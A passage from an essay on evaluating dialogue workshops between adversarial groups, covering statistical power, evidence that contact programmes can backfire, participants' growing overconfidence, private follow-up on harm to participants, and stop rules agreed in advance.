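Ideally, several dialogues would ask the same questions and combine the answers. Twelve dialogues, each with twenty participants and twenty nonparticipants, could together detect an effect of about 0.26 standard deviations. Until then, the evaluator of a single meeting should publish the predictions as a description of what happened to these people, and rely more on written evidence such as a dated briefing or a changed draft. A change to a reporting rule, made by an official after a participant's visit, would be better evidence than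 a small shift in an average.

### Looking for harm

Rouhana rejects many organisers' assumption that any contact between adversaries is better than none, and the newer trials support him. Lowe predicts from his 41 experiments that about a quarter of future contact programmes will have negative effects. In one trial, Lebanese and Syrian young people attended mixed or separate classes for twelve weeks. Those from mixed classes were less prejudiced two weeks later, but also five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The drop came mainly from the Lebanese, the dominant group. The researchers suggested that these participants may have had enough contact for a while.

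False confidence is probably the most likely harm to well-informed scientists, which is why the questionnaire asks how sure they are. Suppose that before the meeting they correctly predict the panel's majority answer to 60% of the questions, and are 65% sure on average. A week afterwards they are right on 65% of the questions but 90% sure, so their overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 25. A minister who relies on them is worse off, because they will give their mistaken predictions with much more conviction. If this happens, the third party should show the participants their scores before they brief anyone.

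The evaluator also has to check whether the workshop harmed any participants. A participant whose colleagues no longer trust her can't carry ideas into policy, and she may not want to put this in writing. It is safer to talk with her privately after six months and ask about lost invitations, trouble at work and anything she now avoids saying. People who don't reply need particular attention, because they may be the ones the workshop harmed, even if everyone else reports that all is well.

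Before the meeting, the organisers should also decide what would make them stop or change the series. They might agree to redesign it if predictions of the panel's answers are no better after six months and nobody has briefed an official. If a participant has lost a job or a clearance because of the meeting, the organisers should suspend the series until they understand why. Such rules are much easier to agree on before anyone has made friends, booked the next meeting or told a funder that the first one was a success.
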